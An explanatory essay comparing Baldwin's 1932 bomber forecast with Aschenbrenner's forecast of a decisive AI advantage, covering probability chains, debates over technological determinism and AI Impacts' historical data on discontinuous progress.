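# Overestimating decisive technologies in forecasts of sudden AI gains

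## What a forecast of a decisive technology assumes

A forecast of a decisive technology is a prediction that a new invention will quickly settle a war, a rivalry between states or the direction of an economy. People made such forecasts about bombers before the Second World War and make them about artificial intelligence today. Even false forecasts matter, because governments act on them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even a groundless fear of an AI-assisted first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

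Stanley Baldwin (1932) told the British House of Commons in his speech *A Fear for the Future* that no power on earth could protect the man in the street and that "the bomber will always get through". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give whoever led in developing it a decisive military advantage.

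Each prediction comes true only if five things happen. A capability has to improve suddenly, someone has to produce the technology in quantity, organisations have to use it well, opponents have to fail to respond in time, and the result has to be large and lasting.

| Step | Baldwin on the bomber | Aschenbrenner on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps | Aircraft can strike any town near an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war | Automated scientists compress a century of military invention into less than a decade |
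| Production in quantity | Air forces already exist, and every airliner is a potential bomber | Robot factories turn out billions of drones |
| Skilled use | Crews find and hit their targets (unstated) | Armed forces absorb the new weapons (mostly unstated) |
| No timely response | Fighters cannot find bombers in a cloudy sky | Older armed forces, and even nuclear deterrents, have no answer |
| Large, lasting result | Bombing destroys European civilisation | The leader completely dominates everyone else |

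Neither man argued for all five. Baldwin concentrated on the defenders. In a speech recorded in Hansard (1932), the official record of Parliament, he reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a city's defenders would have to split the air around it into sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles. If cloud and fog filled 100 cubic miles, he argued, no practicable number of fighters would catch more than the occasional intruder. He did not ask how the bomber's crew would find a town through the same cloud. Less than four years later, in an exchange recorded in Hansard's *Air Defence*, he told the House that methods of combating air attack had made "valuable progress".

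Aschenbrenner argues mainly for invention and production. For skilled use, he relies on the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits technology such as guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth, and leaves out how well the soldiers on either side could use their equipment. He grants that "many frictions" could slow things down but doesn't quantify them.

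### From capability to effect

A technology's capability is what it can do under test conditions, which is different from its effect on the world. For example, a trial flight can show that a bomber is able to carry its load to 20,000 feet, but not whether it will shorten a war.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, divides the path from a new AI ability to its effects on society into three stages. Capability existence begins when the first system has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

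Much of the disagreement about AI timelines arises because people are forecasting different stages. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform an economy. A researcher might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by 2030 while an economist expects no major effect on jobs before 2045, and both may be right.

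These stages don't match the five steps one to one. Deployment covers both production and skilled use, and no stage covers what the opponents do. That omission matters little in a forecast about productivity, but in a forecast about war it leaves out the one step that Baldwin thought worth calculating.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through firms, armies or a whole society. It is slow when the technology yields little without complements, such as skills, organisation, infrastructure and further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. In the studies that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the same timetable for AI. Companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within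 two months of its launch. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong comparison, because the delay with electricity was in integrating it deeply into factories, and millions of people can try a chatbot without any firm reorganising its work.

A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of progress far above its earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and a single invention then adds 200, that is a 20-year jump. Computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. In its larger *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100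 years large, so the chess jump is too small to count as either.

One weakness of the measure is that someone has to judge how the old trend would have continued. It also breaks down where there was no trend. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure, though the change is trivial. AI Impacts excludes such cases.

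Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers measure its speed in different ways. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures how long the gain in capability takes, and calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. The two measures can also disagree, because if systems improve rapidly inside a laboratory before the company releases them, Bostrom's takeoff could be over when the economic statistics had hardly changed.

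A takeoff can happen without a discontinuity. Under recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, each advance might come only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts points out that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, progress would look much like a jump to the people living through it.

A decisive effect, at the other end of the chain, settles a contest or transforms an economy in a way that rivals cannot soon undo. The coalition's victory over the Iraqi army was one. A decisive strategic advantage is far larger, a lead big enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example is evidence that technology can have a decisive effect, but it cannot show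 that anyone could hold a decisive strategic advantage, because the coalition fought one isolated army in a ground war that lasted 100 hours.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) places the idea of a decisive strategic advantage at the centre of what it calls the dominance doctrine. Adherents of this doctrine expect automated AI research to open a lead that nobody can close, and expect that lead to yield new weapons that neutralise opponents cheaply. Adherents of a rival "replacement" doctrine may expect machines to take over nearly all human work, but they foresee no weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. Both camps can accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do at work while disagreeing about what follows from it.

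### Size, speed and exclusivity

A forecast can be wrong about how large an effect will be, how soon it will come, or who will benefit from it. Baldwin was wrong about the size. Bombing in the Second World War killed enormous numbers of people, but European civilisation survived. Someone who had expected electric motors to transform factory productivity within five years would have been about right on the size but decades too early.

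The assumption that only one side will have the technology is the easiest of these to overlook. Baldwin did not make it. He expected air war to ruin every country, with each country's only defence being to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy. Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air power, notes that he saw a slender hope in abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. That remedy makes sense only if every country will have the weapon.

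Aschenbrenner recognizes that his forecast of a decisive advantage depends on exclusivity. In the same chapter, he argues that American laboratories guard their secrets so poorly that China could steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities. He thinks the United States is currently on course to lose the lead that this advantage requires.

The doubts that Rendall and colleagues collect concern different errors, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. The objection that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement, production and integration into practice is about speed. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart an AI-assisted search for an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. His argument is about size, because the new capability might arrive on time and achieve much less than its owner hoped. The objection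 that espionage would make any advantage short-lived is about exclusivity.

However, a forecast that misjudges speed can also misjudge how long one side will have a technology to itself. Aschenbrenner puts the lead that proved decisive in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years of military technology, and suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much. This works if AI packs a century of invention into a decade, so that a lead of two or three calendar years equals 20 to 30 at the old pace. But the coalition's lead was in weapons its troops already had. Suppose that new designs take five years to reach the troops, and that a rival's laboratories are two years behind. The rival then has the designs three years before the leader has equipped anyone, and can use those years to develop a defence.

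Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage may require a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish, and that a state that fears falling behind may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so better AI would not quickly lead to dominance. These arguments depend more on the limits of production and on opposition from rivals than on any limit to machine intelligence.

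### Multiplying the steps, and when not to

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening as the forecast assumes, and success at one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who gives the whole forecast a 70% chance because each step has one overestimates it by a factor of about four.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and understate the chance of the whole chain by treating its steps as independent. If all five steps succeed when a common cause is present and fail when it is absent, and the cause has a 70% chance of being present, then each step has a 70% chance of success, and so does the whole chain. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 17%, which understates the chance fourfold. Most real cases would lie between full independence and complete dependence on one cause. For example, if the cause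 has a 60% chance of being present, and each step independently has a 90% chance of success with it and a 40% chance without it, each step still has a 70% chance overall, and the chance that all five succeed is about 36%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if the forecaster estimates each one assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. The error comes from multiplying stand-alone estimates. Sceptics may be especially tempted to make it, because they can lower the total by dividing the story into more steps. Ten independent steps at 70% each give less than 3%, but a forecaster who splits a step in two should give each half a higher probability than the whole step had. There may also be more than one route to the outcome. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, before anyone had deployed them broadly, if they could shut down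 older armed forces by hacking. If that route has an independent 10% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total rises from 17% to about 25%.

One step can also make another less likely. An alarming jump in capability gives opponents a reason to respond, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about sabotage. In that case the true figure is below 17%, and it could mathematically be as low as zero.

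Treating capability, production and skilled use as independent was a tolerable approximation for the bomber, because a faster aircraft did not build its own factory or train its own crew. AI might come close to doing both. Sarma and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable systems could compress the gaps between capability, deployment and transformation by helping with their own deployment. Those who expect fast diffusion add that such systems could learn on the job and adapt to the organisations that use them. If so, whatever causes a jump in capability also raises the odds of production and skilled use, and multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure.

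The opposing argument is that some delays do not depend on how capable the system is. Regulators have to approve it, courts have to decide who is liable for it, workers and voters may resist it, and robots and factories take time to build. Sarma and colleagues treat the link between capability and diffusion as unsettled and take seriously a future in which AI advances quickly inside laboratories while little changes outside them.

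AI is least dependable as a common cause at the step where opponents must fail to respond. It makes that failure more likely only if they lack comparable AI. A rival with a system nearly as good gets much the same help in designing countermeasures, building weapons and training people to use them, so AI lowers the leader's odds at this step even though it raised them at the earlier ones.

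## Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social outcomes. Someone who holds it can forecast an invention's effects without looking closely at production, training or opponents, on the assumption that all of these will eventually adapt to it. Few people would defend the view in this bare form, but *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians, who have generally sidestepped the idea, can tacitly adopt it, and forecasters run the same risk.

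Determinist arguments usually start from what a device can do. The device makes some action possible, and people adopt it for the advantage that action brings. Using it well takes particular skills, money or forms of organisation, so society rearranges itself to supply them. Any of these steps can fail, though each sounds plausible. The device may offer little that people did not already have, or a society may find some other way to pay for the skills.

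### Heilbroner's two claims

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, found two claims in this remark: that technology develops in a fixed order, and that each stage of technology imposes a certain kind of society. He set the technology of war aside and considered only production.

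He offered three pieces of evidence for the fixed order, while admitting that they fell short of proof. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were working along one frontier. Most advances look small and gradual in retrospect, and nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Scientists also seem able to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

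Heilbroner then explained why an order should exist. People cannot build a machine without the necessary knowledge, but knowledge alone is not enough. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who built practical steam engines in the eighteenth century, struggled to get large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons. Other industries also have to adapt their products to the new machine, which takes specialised firms and capital that builds up slowly.

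Heilbroner's reasons for believing that technology advances in a fixed order are stronger than his evidence. He quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying to show that inventions arrive in clusters. But the same count suggests that inventors who share a goal can reach it in many ways, which is hard to reconcile with his belief in "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His argument also doesn't support forecasts of sudden jumps. Gradual, predictable progress is part of his case for a fixed order, so a large discontinuity would count against it.

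On the social claim, Heilbroner argued that a technology needs a particular workforce and chain of command. Craftsmen could work at home and at varying hours, but the steam-mill required operatives who came to the factory, kept to the machine's schedule and worked under managers. Yet the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries and a very different political system. Heilbroner concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

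Heilbroner conceded that social conditions affect whether a technology is adopted. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Slave labour seems generally to have discouraged the use of machines. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and thought the problem of technological determinism belonged to one historical period, in which markets spread inventions almost automatically and governments had few means of controlling them. He was willing to predict that a society of computers would need technicians and bureaucrats, but not whether capitalists or commissars would run it, which is the kind of question that forecasts of decisive power try to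 answer.

### What the word can mean

In *Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1994), a chapter in Smith's collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three beliefs that go by that name.

The nomological account holds that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave society only one possible course, whatever its members believe or want. One example is the claim that every country with steam engines must end up with industrial capitalism. The normative account holds that technology dominates society because people have come to judge everything by efficiency and have stopped applying ethical or political standards. A hospital fits this description if it buys a machine to process more patients per hour and nobody asks whether the machine improves their care. The third account concerns unintended consequences, the effects of an invention that nobody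 planned or could control. For example, the makers of the first cars did not set out to create suburbs or warm the climate.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account counts as determinism. In the normative account, outcomes depend on people's values, which people can change. Unintended consequences show that inventors are bad at foresight, not that technology obeys a law. The more often inventions surprise everyone, the harder it is to believe that anyone can predict the future from the technology.

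### The stirrup and feudalism

The best-known test of determinist reasoning concerns the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup had produced feudalism, the system in which lords granted land in return for military service.

White built on a theory that Heinrich Brunner proposed in 1887, as Gans (2002) recounts in *The great stirrup controversy*. Brunner argued that feudalism was a side effect of the Franks' turn to mounted shock combat, in which a rider clamps a lance under his arm and charges, so that the weight of horse and man goes into the blow. Warhorses, armour and years of practice were expensive, and the Frankish ruler Charles Martel paid for them by seizing Church land and granting it to men who would serve on horseback. Brunner thought Martel wanted cavalry to meet Muslim horsemen. White rejected that explanation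 and credited the stirrup, which he argued had reached the Franks in the early eighth century and held a rider in the saddle on impact. University of Oxford's *Stirrups* quotes him as writing that few inventions so simple have had "so catalytic an influence on history".

Much of his evidence was indirect. He pointed out that Frankish writers stopped describing riders as leaping onto their horses and began describing them as stepping up, and that foot soldiers stopped using the throwing axe and barbed javelin while swords grew longer. These changes are consistent with the spread of the stirrup, but they do not show how many riders had stirrups or how they used them.

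Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied to White within a year in *Technical Determinism* (1963). Sawyer addressed the stirrup, and Hilton addressed White's similar claims about the heavy plough. Sawyer objected that White had dated the stirrup's arrival, and the new way of fighting that supposedly followed, from very thin evidence, and that the stirrup could not by itself explain the changes it had made possible. The English had stirrups before the Norman Conquest but had not developed Frankish feudalism. White knew this, and answered that the English had failed to grasp what the stirrup was for and had lost at Hastings in 1066 as a result. Sawyer thought that English and Norman methods of fighting had not been very different. Chinese riders also had stirrups by the fourth century and Byzantine cavalry by about 600, and neither society reorganised itself as the Franks did.

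Two later findings were more damaging to White's theory. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup, and Gans credits him with putting the theory to rest. Gans adds that stirrups seem to be a convenience for shock combat rather than a necessity. If so, the stirrup was not sufficient for feudalism, was not necessary for the kind of fighting said to have led to it, and was too rare at the time to have made the difference.

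Some historians think the critics went too far. Kelly DeVries, whose account appears in KPU Pressbooks' *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, finds Sawyer's review excessively harsh. A stirrup does make a rider steadier, and the dispute doesn't show that it had no military value. White's error was to infer the stirrup's adoption and skilled use from the fact that they would connect the device to a social order. Baldwin did something similar when he didn't say how bomber crews would find their targets.

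White's theory nevertheless became a standard story about the Middle Ages. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995), which discusses a similar dispute over gunpowder, suggests that such stories are popular with the public because the determinist account is simple and clear, while the alternatives are messy and the critics have not agreed on a single explanation to replace it. Forecasts of decisive technologies have the same advantage, since "Bombers will destroy our cities" is easier to remember than a list of the conditions under which they might.

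### Choosing what to build and whether to use it

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went further than White's critics by denying that a device has one fixed meaning that could determine its effects. Their main example was the bicycle. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled "Ordinary" because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. These groups had different problems, so they wanted different machines, and makers tried many designs for years before the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle prevailed. Someone who knows only the safety bicycle will see its history as steady improvement and overlook the other designs that could have prevailed.

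Pinch and Bijker's account of the air-filled tyre also supports the determinist view. The tyre's makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win. After that, the racers wanted it for speed. Social groups had defined the problem the tyre was supposed to solve, but the tyre was faster whatever anyone thought of it, and once people were racing, those who refused to use it lost.

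*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that the historian Alex Roland, in *War and Technology* (2016), says technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People choose twice, when they create an invention and when they adopt it. White had used almost the same image in his 1962 chapter on the stirrup, where he wrote that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to enter. White, the most famous determinist in medieval history, therefore rejected determinism in principle. In a later address to the American Historical Association, he said historians could offer no solutions to people trying to assess new technologies, only a sense of how complex and far-reaching the effects of past ones had been.

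The formula holds for a single choice by a single society, but it is less informative about what happens when a hostile neighbour has already adopted the technology.

### Competition as the determinist's best argument

In *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe (2015) complains that critics mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike, and he proposes a mechanism for determinism that he calls military-economic adaptationism. Because societies compete in war and trade, those that adopt effective technology and the institutions needed to use it tend to grow, conquer others or attract imitators. Those that refuse tend to shrink, submit or change their minds. This mechanism doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. People are always free to choose, but over time competition removes many of the choices that would have led to a different outcome.

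Bertram had already argued in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state or culture will survive. The claim is deliberately probabilistic, because a society with better weapons can still lose.

Dafoe uses scale to reconcile the two sides. A historian looking closely sees engineers quarrelling over designs and governments making odd decisions, and concludes that things could have gone differently. Across many societies and long periods, those differences may largely cancel out. Jedlička cites the Gauge Act of 1846, by which Parliament settled a dispute between British companies over track width, as a case of politics steering technology. The Act did steer it, with large financial consequences, but it decided what kind of railway Britain would have at a time when every industrialising country was building railways of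 some kind.

Even an advantage that looks substantial in any one generation needs centuries to make a technology dominant if it works only by eliminating the states that lack it. Suppose that half of all states adopt a technology and half refuse it, and that in each 25-year generation 95% of the adopters survive but only 85% of the others. Adopters make up 53% of the surviving states after one generation, 75% after ten generations (250 years), and 90% after 500 years.

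Imitation is much faster, but it depends on how hard rivals press. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan restricted gun-making and did little to improve its guns for some two centuries, and it faced almost no foreign enemy who could take advantage. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a conscript army and was importing Western technology as quickly as it could. A prediction in 1650 that Japan would eventually need modern firearms would have been correct but useless to a government planning for the next decade, or even the next century.

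Dafoe's mechanism therefore implies that effective technologies will eventually spread among competitors, not that their effects will be sudden. The same pressure that forces a state to adopt a weapon forces its rivals to copy it. Selection could happen in a single round if the first adopter overwhelmed everyone else before they could respond, but that would require a decisive strategic advantage. Competition explains why someone would want such an advantage, but it doesn't show that a new technology would provide one.

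Wars between major powers are infrequent, so peacetime competition selects what governments expect to be effective, and governments can be wrong for a long time before anyone finds out. Technology may also matter less than the changes that accompany it. Morillo compares the military changes of sixteenth-century Europe with similar changes in Japan and concludes that stronger government was the key force in both, with guns secondary. Dafoe can accommodate this because he expects competition to favour institutions as well as equipment, but a forecast based on equipment alone cannot account for it.

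### Determinism in forecasts about AI

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the disagreement about AI's future is a disagreement about how history works. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, from skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, weak ones only likely.

Their clearest example of the strong version is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology improves quickly and then levels off along an S-shaped curve, but claims that a steeper curve follows each one, so that overall progress stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, which he has called our destiny. Fisher and Severini find a less sweeping version in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who sometimes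 explains exponential growth by demand, costs and incentives, and at other times treats it as something technology does by itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called the future that such growth will bring "unstoppable". In Bimber's terms, these claims are nomological, except when Suleyman appeals to incentives, which puts him closer to Dafoe.

It is harder to show that the weak version is determinist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts had probably absorbed the same assumptions, and note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. That is a good reason to distrust the sample, but it does not make the forecast determinist, because a probability estimate allows for other outcomes. The experts could also be right even if they did absorb those assumptions.

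Aschenbrenner is only partly a determinist. He more or less assumes that whoever has the technology will use it skillfully, but his worry about stolen secrets shows that he does not think the winner is already decided. In much of his essay, he tries to change what the American government does.

Belief in inevitability can also alter the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think AGI is coming regardless have a strong motive to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Jedlička describes how the opposite could happen if enough people expect AI to pass some dramatic threshold. Their alarm could lead to laws, strikes or conflict that redirect the technology before it gets there. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The same forecast could therefore speed AI up or slow it down, and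 nobody can tell which by studying the technology alone.

However, Jedlička mainly criticizes people who expect no sudden jump. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes harms from AI, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios each harm only makes the next more likely, and the public hardly resists. Workers have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

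The charge is partly fair, because a slow slide is as determinist as a sudden leap if nobody can stop it. But evidence that people resist does not show that resistance works, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The power loom spread anyway, much as Dafoe would expect. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That assumption may be wrong, but it is about who would win a struggle, so people can argue over it with evidence.

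People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy can make the same mistake if they treat the delay as a law. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fits S-curves to historical trends. In 2005 he used one to estimate that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population, but by Fisher and Severini's figures it has since reached about 92% in the United States. Someone who gives AI four decades because electricity took that long reasons the same way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow diffusion, but they avoid this mistake because they reject determinism and attribute the delay to organisations and rules that people can change, which means the delay can shorten.

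## How often technologies improve in sudden jumps

Heilbroner thought that most technical advances look small and gradual in retrospect. AI Impacts tested that impression by collecting records of past progress and looking for discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count in its own summary. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of the level expected from past progress, and five more clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 were also at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were so short, sparse or uneven that the gap may mean little.

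The ten large jumps make an odd collection. The sizes are those that AI Impacts calculated.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
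| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by any man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
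| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Turning a record into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the team gathered about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. Discover Magazine reported that the team also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for something measurable behind each suggestion. For a suggestion that fishing hooks suddenly became stronger, they might have looked for data on the hooks' strength, their yearly cost and how many fish one hook could catch. The team dropped many suggestions because it found no usable data.

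From the years of progress that a new record represents at the old rate, the researchers subtract the years that actually passed since the last record. If the measure had been rising by a fixed amount each year, the formula is:

jump = (new record − last record) ÷ yearly gain − years since last record

If it had been rising by a fixed percentage each year, logarithms replace the plain difference:

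jump = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ *g* − years since last record

Here *g* is the earlier growth rate, ln(last record ÷ first record) divided by the years between those two records. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and that a new device takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once counts as no jump.

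The atomic bomb shows how much the choice between the two formulas matters. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly 1,000 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 had a rating of about 4,500.

On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years means one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, so the bomb came about 5,600 years early. On a linear trend, gaining 1.5 points in 1,000 years means gaining 0.0015 a year, so the next 4,498 points would have taken about 3 million years.

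AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential progress and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, because chemical explosives had improved a little more slowly in the unrounded data. It adds that other assumptions, including a linear trend, still give more than 3,000 years. That is correct, but the linear figure is about a thousand times higher.

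A handful of explosives spread over a millennium is too little data to show which trend is right. The atomic bomb was a large jump on either trend, but the number of years is not a reliable measure of how much changed, because it depends as much on how slow the old trend was. AI Impacts puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, which would make it a bigger jump than the atomic bomb. But the tower was only about twice as tall as the largest pyramid. Builders had barely raised the record in more than four thousand years, so almost any real increase would have taken millennia at the old rate. On the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, the tower was only 54 years ahead.

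Whether a technology made a notable jump sometimes depends on the trend used for comparison. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the independent researcher Nuño Sempere measured jumps in the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if travel times had been falling by a fixed number of hours a year, and 27.5 years ahead if they had been falling by a fixed percentage. The percentage trend is the better choice here, because subtracting a fixed number of hours every year would eventually give a negative travel time.

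The *Great Eastern* is harder to judge. British warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400. But the curve that removes the jump is also a terrible forecast. It implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and on many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

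The AI Impacts researchers dealt with such doubts by marking a jump as "robust" when they judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record broke from it. Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but it is not robust because there was only one recent crossing to compare it with. The judgement is subjective, though Grace would be surprised if more careful work added or removed more than three of the ten large robust events.

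### Why some records leap

The atomic bomb used a new physical phenomenon. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while an atomic bomb splits nuclei, which hold far more energy for their weight. AI Impacts attributes the jump in power per weight to that difference, and not directly to the chain reaction in which each split nucleus sets off others. As Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have in mind a different discontinuity, the chain reaction, which turns a nearly inert pile of material into a violently reactive one as someone adds more to it.

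New physics also surprised experts on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. After 1957, physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

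A technology can also jump ahead on one measure when steady progress on another crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster every year without affecting the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown's plane had enough range to cross without stopping. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement raised the record all at once.

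Intercontinental missiles had to be fast to reach the threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be launched fast enough to cover the distance. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile launched at the best angle to travel a distance *R* moves over the ground at √(*gR*/2), where *g* is now the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots, in line with Grace's estimate. The record for carrying a payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots in 1945, so any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean had to be more than twenty times as fast.

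Thresholds do not always produce jumps. If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, aircraft might have been nearly as fast as missiles by the time a missile could cross the Atlantic. Jumps of this kind are partly predictable. In the early 1950s, someone could have foreseen this one by plotting the range and speed of rockets, but not from transatlantic records alone.

The remaining mechanism is unusually high spending, which is the hardest to separate from the others. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts this at roughly 1% of American output in 1943, spread over a few years. Physicists began to think such a weapon plausible only around 1939. The spending may have been a result of the coming jump as well as a cause, because there was little point in spending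 small sums each year on a weapon that needed an enormous sum before it would work at all.

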